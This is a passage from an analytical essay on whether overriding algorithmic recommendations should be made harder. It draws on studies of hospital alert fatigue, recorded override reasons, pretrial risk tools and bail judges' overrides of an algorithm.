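|---|---|---|
| Click to close | 2.3 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Give a reason | 7.1 seconds | 50 seconds |
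| Rewrite the order | 2 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Get outside approval | 10 minutes | 70 minutes |

The first two times come from Duke's wards, and the other two are the invented figures from the earlier example. Requiring a reason every time would add 34 seconds to the shift, while heeding every alert would take 14 minutes, so a tired doctor would have a much stronger incentive to override alerts than to heed them. TechTarget also repeats a claim that clinicians may spend up to an hour a day sorting through notifications. That is so far above the Duke measurements that it presumably includes other kinds of messages.

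The Duke researchers doubt that the time spent causes alert fatigue, because the total was so small. They suspect the cause is the interruptions themselves, which break a doctor's concentration even if each lasts only two seconds. Giving seven reasons in a shift might therefore be more irritating than the total of 34 seconds suggests. In the threshold model, c should include that irritation as well as the time.

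People also get faster with practice. Duke introduced an alert that made doctors explain what they intended to do about a patient's high blood pressure. Their median response time was 10 seconds in the first two months and 6 seconds from the third month on. The form hadn't changed, so doctors had either become quicker at thinking about blood pressure or learned which option to select. A trial that lasted only a few weeks would overstate how much work it takes to give a required reason.

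The researchers suggest that requiring several steps for critical alerts might make clinicians think longer. Safety alerts did stay open longer than others, for 5.2 seconds compared with 2.6, but they were also more likely to require clinicians to type something or change an order. The researchers couldn't tell whether longer times led to better care, and the example of Strom's required reason suggests we shouldn't assume that they do.

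### Waiting for permission

Hospitals require outside approval for restricted antibiotics and some scans. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, lists pharmacists and medical specialists among the experts a doctor may have to consult. Getting approval can take a few minutes of the doctor's time, but the patient may wait much longer.

The person who gives approval may know something the doctor doesn't, so a fall in orders can be an improvement. One study in Powers and colleagues' review linked a hard stop to fewer unnecessary MRI scans for lower back pain. Delaying a scan does little harm to a patient with ordinary back pain, but delaying an antibiotic may do great harm to a patient with a serious infection.

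Suppose doctors make 100 requests for a restricted antibiotic, a specialist refuses 20, and each request takes 45 minutes. If all her decisions are right, the rule prevents 20 unsuitable prescriptions and makes 80 patients wait a combined 60 hours for a drug they need. The hospital could avoid most of that harm by letting doctors give a first dose immediately and seek approval before the second. The rule would still limit unsuitable courses of treatment, but it couldn't prevent unsuitable first doses.

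These figures leave out the doctors who never ask. A junior doctor who doesn't want to wake a specialist might choose an unrestricted antibiotic that works less well or kills a wider range of bacteria than necessary. She might order a CT scan because an MRI needs permission. The hospital would have no record of a request, refusal or delay. A high approval rate could be a bad sign if it meant that doctors asked only when they were certain of approval.

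Counting requests can't detect avoidance, so a hospital would have to compare what patients with the same condition received before and after the rule, including the unrestricted alternatives. Researchers found the delays in the nearly hard stop trial because they tracked what happened to patients as well as what clinicians clicked.

Heeding an alert usually takes more work than overriding it, but approval rules can also reverse this. Suppose a hospital's software flags possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospital protocol requires the nurse to draw blood unless a doctor approves skipping the test. Her patient has leukaemia, and she thinks the alert is wrong because she knows his cancer caused his abnormal white blood cell count. Overriding the alert would take her longer than heeding it, because reaching the doctor takes fifteen minutes and drawing blood takes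 five.

The nurse's net burden is ten minutes, compared with nearly minus two minutes for the doctor who dismissed the ibuprofen warning, so she draws the blood. The patient gets an unnecessary needle and the laboratory runs an unnecessary test. The hospital records a prompt response to the alert, and its override rate looks excellent because nurses have no quick way to disagree.

Requiring a doctor's approval may reduce the nurse's fear of blame. If she skipped the test on her own authority and the patient did have sepsis, she would have to answer for it alone, but a doctor who approved the decision would share the responsibility. The rule might therefore make overriding more attractive to a nurse who is afraid of blame and can easily reach a doctor. If she can't find one, the rule adds a delay without protecting anyone.

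### Making a warning easier to heed

A hospital that wants clinicians to follow more alerts can make them easier to follow instead of harder to override. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes an alert at Sanford Health, an American health system, for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. The alert removes the unsuitable painkiller by default and offers an order for naproxen, which those genes don't affect in the same way, so the doctor doesn't have to think of a replacement or enter it from scratch.

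This changes the default as well as the effort, so either could explain a high acceptance rate. It also makes the easiest response dangerous if the patient shouldn't take naproxen for some other reason.

Another approach is to let the prescriber hand the work to someone else. *Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use*, the plan for a randomised trial, describes an alert with a button that asks a pharmacist to review the prescription and recommend changes. A prescriber who thinks the warning may be right but doesn't have time to work out a better dose can click the button instead of dismissing the alert.

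Some evidence supports sending alerts to someone other than the prescriber. The one design that Hussain and colleagues found successful, tailoring alerts to clinical roles, included sending them to pharmacists. They suggest that delegation may make the task mentally easier, and that advice from a person may be more polite than a pop-up. In another clinic, a "stealth" alert went to staff who monitor patients on warfarin instead of to prescribers, who had no extra clicks. After it was introduced, the share of patients who had a blood test within five days of starting an interacting drug rose from 34 to 39 percent.

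Five points is a modest gain, and by the researchers' measure, the pharmacist's call in Strom's trial was much less effective than the nearly hard stop. But delegation didn't require anyone to block a treatment that a patient might need. It does require more staff time, five hours a day if a pharmacist spends five minutes on each of 60 daily alerts.

### Alerts from machine learning

Most of the alerts in these studies follow fixed rules. If a patient's drug list includes both warfarin and ibuprofen, the software displays a warning, and the doctor can see exactly why. A machine-learning alert estimates a risk from patterns in past patients' records. Chen and colleagues expect most medical AI to assist clinicians through similar decision support software. They add that researchers still don't know which features of that software matter with or without AI.

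Completing a menu or waiting for a pharmacist should take about as long whether a rule or a learned model triggered the alert. Strom's trials therefore suggest that requiring clinicians to give a reason for an override will do little on its own when heeding a machine-learning alert means rewriting an order, and that a much heavier burden will block some treatment that patients need.

The override rates carry over less well because they depend on how often alerts are right. A model that used a patient's test results might produce fewer false warnings than a rule that reacts to every pair of drugs, which would give doctors less reason to override. But doctors already in the habit of closing pop-ups within three seconds might not notice the improvement.

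Writing a reason for overriding a model could also be harder, as it may have been for Allegheny's screeners, who knew little about how their tool worked. A doctor can answer a warning about ibuprofen by typing that the patient will take it for two days. If a model gives a patient a 30 percent risk of sepsis without showing why, the doctor may have to check the whole record or write something vague.

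It may also be unclear what counts as heeding an alert. A drug interaction alert calls for a specific change, while a sepsis alert may require only that someone assess the patient. A nurse could do that and record it in a minute. If accepting an alert takes so little work, a high acceptance rate is almost no evidence that treatment changed.

A trial of machine-learning alerts would need to record information that trials of older alerts often left out. Of the 106 trials that Chen and colleagues reviewed, only six mentioned how many other decision support tools the hospital used, and only three reported monitoring the software's performance over time. Both gaps matter more for a learned model, whose accuracy can decline as patients and treatments change. If clinicians began overriding such an alert more often, the hospital would need performance monitoring to tell whether they were tired of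 the alert or had noticed it becoming less accurate.

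## What the recorded reasons say

In Strom's study, requiring a reason had no measurable effect on what doctors prescribed, but a hospital may still want reasons on file. Their usefulness depends on what people write.

### Three uses for a reason

An organisation can ask for a reason for each override to make the reviewer think first, to let someone else check the decision, or to show designers where the system goes wrong. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) lists versions of all three purposes, though it found little published work on why hospitals collect reasons. It adds that a note made at the time may help a doctor defend herself if a patient later comes to harm.

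The requirements for an override reason depend on how it will be used. Asking for a reason can make someone think only if the question comes before the decision takes effect and she can't answer it without considering the case. Nobody has to keep her answer for this purpose. If a second person will check the decision, the record has to reach that person and include a fact they can verify. Designers need to know what the recommendation got wrong, in a form they can compare across many cases.

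The reasons doctors record for overriding alerts range from clinical explanations to meaningless text. A primary care doctor in Chicago ordered a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, for a man aged at least 76, and an alert advised against it. The doctor wrote that the patient had bone pain and had refused follow-up after an earlier high PSA, and that the test was to rule out cancer that had spread. A doctor at a hospital in Saudi Arabia typed "Gjgfh" as the reason for overriding a medication alert.

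| Use | Reason for the PSA test | "Gjgfh" |
|---|---|---|
| Make the reviewer think | Perhaps, unless the doctor already had all this in mind | Almost certainly not |
| Let others check | Yes, because a colleague can look for the symptom and the old result | No |
| Show designers the fault | Yes, because the alert took no account of either fact | Only that the box isn't working |

Even the good entry isn't proof that writing it changed anyone's thinking. Proof would require comparing people who had to write a reason with people who didn't, as Tao and colleagues did in their experiment.

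A meaningless entry doesn't prove that the decision was bad. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals. Doctors typed a reason for only 13,461 of them, and 68 percent of those entries were nonsense, such as "Gjgfh". But when two clinical pharmacists checked 307 overrides against the patients' records, they judged 79 percent appropriate.

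### Reasons from a menu

Most hospitals offer a list of reasons to choose from. Wright and colleagues collected a year of data on drug interaction alerts from ten American healthcare organisations. In 2016, clinicians there overrode 91 percent of 3.1 million alerts and chose a listed reason about two million times:

| Reason chosen | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 795,990 | 40% |
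| Not clinically significant, or the alert is wrong | 411,782 | 20% |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 365,734 | 18% |
| Patient tolerated the drugs before | 117,923 | 6% |
| Dose adjusted | 101,593 | 5% |
| Nothing to do with drug interactions | 84,911 | 4% |
| Someone else's responsibility | 52,886 | 3% |
| Agrees with the alert but overrode it | 11,969 | 1% |
| Anything else | 68,018 | 3% |

About two in five recorded reasons were promises of a later action, such as a blood test. Doctors nearly always had to order that test separately, because only one organisation let clinicians order precautions from inside the alert, and only for a few interactions. The data don't show how often doctors followed through. A hospital could find out by searching the charts of patients on warfarin for a clotting test in the week after someone chose "will monitor".

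Most of the reasons in newer data are also promises. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times, and in 661 of those cases they said they would do something later, most often repeat the measurement. Some presumably did, since doctors often close an alert and deal with the problem afterwards.

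The 20 percent who dismissed the alert as wrong or insignificant may be the most useful to designers. But this category combines "inaccurate warning" with "low risk", and a hospital would need to correct an inaccurate rule, whereas it could turn an accurate but trivial one into a passive notice. Wright and colleagues also had no data on which drugs had triggered the alerts, so they couldn't say which alerts to change.

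Some clinicians gave "patient is NOT pregnant" or "patient does not have stated allergy" as their reason for overriding a drug interaction alert. Seven of the ten organisations offered at least one irrelevant reason, often because they used the same menu for every kind of medication alert. The 4 percent who chose an irrelevant reason are a minimum estimate of those who answered carelessly, because a sensible reason picked at random looks the same as a considered one.

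When a doctor chose "defer to pharmacist", the software didn't necessarily send the pharmacist anything. Wright and colleagues recommend that the software require the doctor to name the person responsible, and then require that person to review the order. Even when pharmacists reviewing orders do see the reasons, they often find them ambiguous, according to Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*.

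The overall percentages depend heavily on one organisation, which required a reason for every override and supplied two thirds of the total. They also depend on which reasons each menu offered. "Will monitor" was the most common kind of reason, but only five organisations included it.

A mandatory menu can let doctors override an alert without explaining why. The Saudi hospitals required doctors to select an option, but about four in five overrides had no explanation. Doctors selected "no overridden reason selected" in 38 percent of overrides and "physician approved override" in another 43 percent. The second option only restates that a physician overrode the alert.

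### Reasons in a doctor's own words

Meeker and colleagues' trial found that visible justifications reduced unsuitable antibiotic prescribing, and it would be an obvious source of better written reasons. Under its protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, physicians were to sort the justifications by whether they followed guidelines, fell under an exception or did neither. But when Brown, Zelch and colleagues published *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* in 2022, six years after the trial's results, they knew of no other study of such visible justifications in ordinary primary care.

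Brown and colleagues examined 560 justifications that 50 clinicians in Chicago wrote during three pilot projects in 2019. The alerts worked like those in the antibiotic trial, but they concerned opioids and, for older people, risky medication and unnecessary tests.

Clinicians wrote something in 64 percent of cases. The average entry was 29 characters long, exactly the length of one that read "pain not responsive to nsaids". The researchers sorted the entries into three themes:

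- a diagnosis or symptom, such as "kidney stone"
- details of the patient's situation, such as earlier treatments that had failed or a plan to prescribe for only a few days
- a conversation with the patient, which one clinician recorded in full as "discussed"

Three physicians then judged whether each justification was clinically appropriate. They rated 29 percent as appropriate and 6 percent as inappropriate, and couldn't tell for the other 65 percent. They disagreed enough on 70 percent of the entries to need a discussion. Reasons for opioid prescriptions were the hardest to judge. The physicians were uncertain about more than 70 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of the reasons for urine tests.

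The physicians saw only the justification, whereas a supervisor or colleague could open the rest of the patient's record. The 65 percent therefore measures how rarely a short note is enough by itself, and is weak evidence of how often the prescribing was wrong. A short note can still help a checker if it tells her where to look. She can check "has tried 4 other therapies" against the medication history, but "benefits outweigh risk" gives her no specific fact to look up.

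### Finding broken alerts

Recorded reasons have proved most useful for finding faults in the software. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) studied the rules behind alerts at a Boston health system and classified each rule that had at least ten override comments. The comments revealed malfunctions in 26 percent of all active rules in the system. Aaron and colleagues treat that as a minimum, since a rule can malfunction without anyone complaining. They also found that searching for irritable words was an easy way to pick out comments worth reading.

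The idea came about by accident. According to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*, a student researcher reading overrides at the same institution noticed some odd comments and uncovered five malfunctions. No one there had been using the accumulated reasons to look for faults.

Few hospitals seem to read the comments users leave when they override alerts, which may be because reading thousands of them takes time. *Why do users override alerts?*, a study at Vanderbilt University's medical centre, used a large language model to summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts, after the researchers removed entries that were blank, a single character, "ok" or apparently a password. Summaries could make the work faster, but they can't show why someone overrode an alert if that person gave no reason.

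A form that gives designers useful feedback may be a poor way to check doctors' decisions. A doctor who thinks only the software team will read her comment might write that the alert is ridiculous because the patient stopped taking the drug last week. If colleagues and the patient can read it, she may write "risks and benefits discussed". A hospital that wants both feedback and a record for checking decisions could add a separate button for reporting faults, as Allegheny County did for scores that seemed wrong.

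### Written reasons in bail hearings

In *Requiring Written Bail Determinations*, Smith (2026) proposes that a court write out its reasons whenever it orders anything stricter than release on a promise to return.

His main example involves a bail schedule rather than an algorithm. The schedule, a list that sets an amount for each offence, worked much like a default recommendation. In Harris County, Texas, as many as 45 people would appear by video one after another, for a minute or two each. Hearing officers departed from the schedule in about 18 percent of cases in 2015, and judges who reviewed misdemeanour cases a business day later changed the amount less than 1 percent of the time.

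Under Smith's rule, a judge who requires bail would have to give reasons even if the schedule proposes it. An ordinary override rule would require reasons only for departing from the recommendation. The two rules would have the same effect for Kentucky's low-risk defendants, because the recommendation there was release. In Harris County, an override rule would have required no reasons from a hearing officer who applied the schedule to all 45 people.

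He expects that having to write out her reasons will make a judge engage with the law and with the person in front of her, which should leave less room for bias and mental shortcuts. He also expects the effort to signal that the decision is serious, and the written record to let the public and reviewing courts hold her to her reasons.

The obvious objection to requiring written reasons is the workload. Two federal appeals courts have rejected similar requirements as impractical, including one to give reasons aloud. If 30 of those 45 defendants each needed five minutes of writing (an invented figure), a session of about 90 minutes would last four hours. Smith replies that a system that can't explain its decisions is prosecuting more people than it can treat fairly, and that the extra work might discourage it from doing so. That may be true, but an officer with 45 cases in an afternoon can't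 reduce the number of prosecutions.

Delay could hurt the defendants the rule is meant to help, because they may sit in jail while the judge writes. Research that Smith cites found that detention made people in Harris County 25 percent more likely to plead guilty, for reasons unrelated to guilt. Smith therefore wants judges to give their reasons at the hearing or within a short, fixed time.

Smith also expects some judges to fall back on boilerplate. His remedy is to require case-specific facts and quick review by another court. Under that standard, a Kentucky judge couldn't simply say "flight risk". But a short deadline makes copying more tempting, and requiring more detail makes the deadline harder to meet. Review also can't help when no one appeals, and Smith notes that defendants in federal courts rarely appeal detention decisions. He concedes that his remedies may not entirely eliminate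 delay or evasion.

### What an audit of overrides misses

If an organisation requires reasons only for overrides, its records can help explain mistaken overrides but not mistaken acceptances. Suppose a hospital's software makes 1,000 recommendations in a month and 100 of them are wrong. If doctors override 80 recommendations and write a good reason every time, they have still accepted at least 20 wrong ones without recording why.

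| | Decisions | Reasons on file | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 80 | 80 | 30 mistaken overrides |
| Acceptances | 920 | 0 | 50 missed errors |

An auditor who compares the 80 reasons with the patients' charts can find all 30 mistaken overrides. If eight of them relied on an out-of-date test result, she can suggest showing the newest result on the screen. Her report will be accurate and useful, but it won't include the 50 missed errors, so managers may conclude that doctors trust the software too little.

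She could look for missed errors by reading a random sample of the acceptances. If she read 92 of the 920, she would expect to find about five errors, from which she could conclude only that the total was probably between 15 and 110. She would need to read several hundred charts to get a reasonably precise figure.

She still couldn't tell from the sample why the doctors had accepted bad recommendations. Perhaps 30 of the 50 errors got through because nobody looked closely, and 20 because the doctor noticed the error but didn't want to fill in the form. More careful checking would help with the 30 and a shorter form with the 20, but the records of both groups are identical.

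Requiring a one-line reason for acceptances too would help auditors identify careless ones, because they could check a statement such as "kidney function normal on Tuesday". It wouldn't identify acceptances made to avoid filling in a form, since hardly anyone would write that down, but an anonymous survey might.

The gap matters less where accepting a recommendation reveals whether it was right. In Allegheny, investigations test the high-risk flags that staff accept, and the written reasons cover the ones they override. Bail is similar under Smith's rule, because the reasons would cover the people whom courts didn't release. In a hospital, though, a patient who goes without a drug because of a wrong alert may recover more slowly without anyone connecting the delay to the alert.

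Neither kind of reason covers recommendations that the system should have made but didn't, because clinicians can't comment on an alert they never saw. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their justifications. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) found that malfunctions were common and often lasted a long time, and that missing alerts were particularly hard to detect.

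### Changing the inputs

A reviewer can also avoid giving a reason by changing the information the system uses until it recommends what she wants. The records then show that she accepted the recommendation. Researchers suspected this at one hospital in Powers and colleagues' review, and a Virginia pretrial officer described doing something close to it.

*Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) draws on interviews with 74 people who work with pretrial risk assessments, 48 of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there interview defendants in jail, score them and pass a recommendation to the judge. An officer who disagrees with the tool can record a formal override but must give the court a short written justification. Under state guidelines, officers should not override more than 15 percent of recommendations.

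One officer talked about two of the inputs, whether a defendant has a job and whether he has a history of drug abuse. If a defendant was close to the line between a recommendation for and against release, the officer would "play with it and change it to see where it falls". The change usually made no difference to the recommendation. When it did, the officer sometimes kept it if he thought it was legitimate.

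He didn't say that he was avoiding the paperwork, and the inputs are open to interpretation. One officer told Riley that a defendant needed 20 hours of work a week to count as employed, and another in the same agency said 30. Choosing between two defensible answers is different from making up a job for a defendant. But an officer who picks the answer after seeing which recommendation it produces is in effect overriding the tool, and the court receives no explanation.

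Other workarounds leave more of a trace. Riley notes that officers can get around the 15 percent limit by describing "mitigating" or "aggravating" circumstances to the court without recording an override. This also takes writing, so officers are more likely to do it to avoid the limit than to save effort.

Effort does seem to explain a problem at an earlier stage. Pretrial officers in one jurisdiction suspected that jail staff were falsely reporting that defendants had declined interviews, to avoid arranging them. A defendant who isn't interviewed gets no score, and a judge may take the missing score as a sign that he was uncooperative.

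These practices can make an official override rate badly understate how often officers disagree with the tool. Suppose officers receive 200 recommendations and disagree with 45. They formally override 30, which is the limit, change the inputs for eight and write a note to the court about the other seven. The agency reports an override rate of 15 percent, but its officers disagreed 22.5 percent of the time. Anyone studying the eight cases with changed inputs would count them as evidence that officers trust the tool.

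Changing an input can be a legitimate correction. Some of Brown and colleagues' alerts would never have appeared if the clinician had already entered the patient's symptoms or history in the right field, and the researchers expect clinicians to learn this. Entering a real symptom makes the record more complete and the alert more accurate, but a doctor who adds one only to make the alert go away leaves a false diagnosis in the record for the next doctor.

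Software could help to tell these apart by saving every version of the inputs with the time of each change. A reviewer would have little reason to question a correction made before the recommendation appeared, but more reason to check one that reversed the recommendation a minute afterwards. The later correction might still be honest, since an unexpected result is a good reason to recheck the data. Kentucky has gone further by calculating its scores in state-run call centres, with a tool that needs no interview. But its pretrial officers still write reports for the judge, and Riley points out that they can influence the decision by choosing which facts to emphasise.

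## Whether overriding should be harder than accepting

Reviewers who work around an override rule spoil some of the records it produces, but an office might accept that loss if the rule improved its decisions. The case for making overriding harder than accepting has four premises:

1. The system is more accurate than the reviewer on average.
2. Overrides on average make decisions worse.
3. The burden removes more bad overrides than good ones, allowing for how much harm each kind of mistake does.
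4. No cheaper measure does as well.

Whether a burden on overriding helps depends more on which overrides it prevents than on whether most overrides are good or bad. A burden that stopped mainly good overrides would do harm even if most overrides were bad. Evidence about the accuracy of systems and overrides can make it more likely that a burden helps, but can't settle the question.

### Accurate systems and useful reviewers

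Algorithms often predict better than people. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019). People who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm.

Other systems are much worse. Green (2022) reports in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that Detroit's police chief admitted his department's facial recognition system was wrong 96 percent of the time. A single system can also be reliable about some things and not others. At the teaching hospital that Nanji and colleagues studied, nearly every override of a duplicate drug alert was appropriate, but almost none of the overrides of kidney alerts were.

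Even a reviewer who is less accurate than the system can improve its decisions if she is usually right when she overrides it. Suppose the system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and the reviewer alone would get 200 wrong. If she overrides only 50 recommendations and is right about 40 of them, she corrects 40 errors and introduces 10, which leaves 70 cases wrong.

### How bail judges' overrides turned out

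Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for about 16 percent of defendants and release for the rest. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 12 percent of the cases where it recommended release and 54 percent of those where it recommended detention.

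A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers did, even if she agrees with its ranking of who is most dangerous. To avoid mistaking this preference for a lack of skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how many people would have missed court or been arrested if she had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

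Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied on how the court assigned cases. Because judges worked rotating shifts, those on similar shifts saw similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. They estimated that 14.7 percent of defendants would have missed court or been arrested if the court had released everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each score cut-off to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at different release rates.

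On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 percent did worse than if they had released defendants at random. The actual misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9 percent, higher than the estimate for releasing everyone.

The 69 percent estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 42 to 97 percent. The 90 percent figure is firmer. It stayed similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, and in each subgroup of defendants they examined, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90 percent figure in the 2025 journal version.

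The study treats preventing misconduct as the judge's only aim because the law there required judges to consider nothing else. A judge who released a mother so she could look after her children might have made a humane decision that was counted as poor in the study.

### What the better judges did differently

About 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. The researchers couldn't reliably rank individual judges, so they compared a group that probably included most of the better ones with the other judges. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. The better judges' advantage seems to have come from how they used information the algorithm didn't have.

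The weaker judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors, such as a threat to a witness, even though these factors did predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often used supervision and drug and alcohol conditions.

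Weaker judges also reacted to frightening cases unrelated to the defendants in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

Neither experience nor a law degree predicted which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The researchers call their evidence on these differences suggestive, and 62 judges are probably too few to support a stronger claim.

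The cited studies from other fields have mixed results. Hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations hired worse employees, and many doctors who departed from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat did no better than if they had chosen at random. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

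### Green's alternative to relying on overrides

Green surveyed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a computer, 14 emphasised that staff keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He concluded that research gives little support to any of these approaches, because people tend to follow wrong advice and override good advice. He mentions contrary evidence from the study of Allegheny's miscalculated scores, where staff caught many errors.

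Although he thinks overrides usually do harm, he doesn't propose discouraging them. He argues that if an agency doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify its choice in writing, with evidence that staff can oversee the system, and get public approval. The people who chose the algorithm would therefore have to explain their decision, whereas an override form requires an explanation from the person who disagrees with the algorithm.

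Green's review supports the premise that overrides make decisions worse. But he lists written justification and supervisor approval for overrides among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate, so his review doesn't establish that requiring them prevents the harmful overrides.

### Which overrides a burden removes

Making overrides harder favours reviewers who are confident and willing to spend time, but neither quality guarantees accuracy. Participants in the fact-checking experiment overrated their own information, and a reviewer's willingness to fill in a form may depend mainly on how busy she is.

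The bail study gives another reason for doubt. The weaker judges' mistakes would have been easy to justify on a form, because a reason like "no telephone" is short and easy to check. It takes longer to explain why treatment would make a particular defendant safe to release. A form could therefore stop more good overrides than bad ones, although the study didn't test this because it didn't vary the paperwork.

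Goodwin's forecasting experiment is evidence for making overrides harder, because requiring a reason for changes improved accuracy. But the weaker judges would have had plenty of reasons to write down, unlike someone who changes a forecast on a whim, so the same requirement might not have stopped them from overriding.

The override rate can't show which of these effects is stronger. Suppose ten reviewers each make 20 overrides a month. Nine of them are right 8 times out of 20 and the tenth is right 16 times, so 88 of the 200 overrides are correct and 112 are mistaken. A form then stops 100 of them. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the result depends on which 100:

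| Overrides the form stops | Correct ones stopped | Mistaken ones stopped | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each reviewer's, good and bad alike | 44 | 56 | 12 fewer |
| Mostly mistaken ones | 25 | 75 | 50 fewer |
| Mostly correct ones | 60 | 40 | 20 more |

A court could find out by requiring the form in randomly chosen cases and then comparing outcomes. Suppose the algorithm recommends detention for 2,000 defendants, and in half of those cases a judge who wants to release the defendant has to fill in a form. The results might be:

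| | No form | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 540 | 400 |
| Released, then missed court or arrested | 108 | 70 |

The form stopped 140 releases. Since the two groups are otherwise alike, those 140 people account for the difference of 38 in misconduct, a rate of 27 percent. If the court thinks only a risk above 40 percent justifies detention, the form stopped releases that were good on average, but if the cut-off is 20 percent, the form helped. This calculation assumes that the form didn't lead judges to release anyone they would otherwise have detained.

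Such a trial would have to be large. With 1,000 defendants in each group, chance could move the difference of 38 by about 25 up or down. The city in the bail study had only about 6,000 recommendations to detain in nearly three and a half years. Even a trial that included all of them would estimate the 27 percent only to within about ten percentage points.

### Cheaper ways to reduce bad overrides

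Strong evidence that overrides do harm on average is also evidence against having people review recommendations at all. An agency could instead let the system decide, which would save the reviewers' time as well as the time spent on forms. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating release decisions, at the judges' existing release rates, would prevent about 300 incidents of misconduct a year.

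Someone defending the burden can answer that the law may require a human decision, or that a few good reviewers make review worthwhile. But a form that applies to everyone also discourages the good reviewers. An agency would struggle to exempt them, because the researchers couldn't reliably identify the good judges even with an average of 600 cases per judge.

The bail study suggests two other measures. The agency could supply the algorithm with the information that the better judges use, or give judges regular feedback on released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. Neither makes a good override harder. But the feedback would leave out people a judge detained unnecessarily, so it might make her too strict.

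An agency could also withhold uncertain recommendations, as McLaughlin and Spiess propose. This might affect how people treat the remaining advice. In an experiment reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants who saw themselves as experts were more receptive to an AI system's advice if it had abstained earlier. This effect did not detectably vary with participants' actual accuracy, so greater acceptance wouldn't necessarily mean better decisions.

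### Rare and serious errors

Critics of making overrides harder argue that average accuracy is the wrong test. An office keeps a human reviewer partly to catch the rare recommendation that is disastrously wrong, such as one based on another patient's test results. Suppose an override form prevents 60 ordinary mistaken overrides a year but leads reviewers to accept two wrong recommendations, each 50 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. The office makes 58 fewer mistakes, but total harm rises because the two errors do as much harm as 100 ordinary ones.

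Angelova and colleagues partly addressed this by weighting each type of misconduct by its cost to society. By that measure, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. But they used the lowest available cost within each type of offence, so a murder counted the same as an assault. This kept a few extreme crimes from dominating the result, but it also means the check is weak evidence about rare, catastrophic errors.

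A defender could reply that serious errors are often obvious. A doctor who sees that a recommendation relies on another patient's results won't accept it just to avoid a ten-minute form. This fits the threshold model, in which the effort of overriding matters less when a missed error is worse. In Allegheny, staff discounted many miscalculated scores even though an approval rule was in force.

This reply covers errors the reviewer has already noticed. A form may also make her less likely to open the patient's chart and discover that the results belong to someone else.

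### Harm that falls on someone else

The defender's reply also assumes that the reviewer cares enough about the consequences. She has to fill in the form to override a bad recommendation, but a patient or a family suffers if she accepts it. Suppose the harm to them is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes of work. If she gives it only a hundredth of that weight, it counts as ten minutes to her, and a ten-minute form is enough to make her let the error pass.

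Defenders can point out that mistaken overrides, too, harm people other than the decision-maker, such as a harmless defendant whom a judge detains. After hearing a frightening case, judges in the bail study were 5.2 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation to release, while misconduct rates hardly changed. Having to explain such an override would give the judge a small burden of her own to consider.

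Which argument is stronger depends on what the reviewer finds easiest or safest. If a judge protects herself from criticism by detaining people, making it harder to override a recommendation to release could improve her decisions. But if a tired nurse already prefers to agree with an alert and move on, making it harder to disagree will make her even more likely to agree.

### Consistency and equal treatment

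Even a burden that left accuracy unchanged might make decisions more consistent. Judges in the bail study saw similar defendants, but their release rates ranged from just above 70 percent to over 95 percent, so a defendant's chance of release depended heavily on the judge. If a form led both strict and lenient judges to follow the algorithm more often, their release rates would differ less.

Requiring a form for overrides might also limit biased discretion. After a frightening case, judges' release rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. *Man and machine* cites Stevenson and Doleac's finding that race, age, employment and marital status predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's advice in sentencing. Someone who values equal treatment might accept missing a few more of the algorithm's errors to get fewer decisions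 like these.

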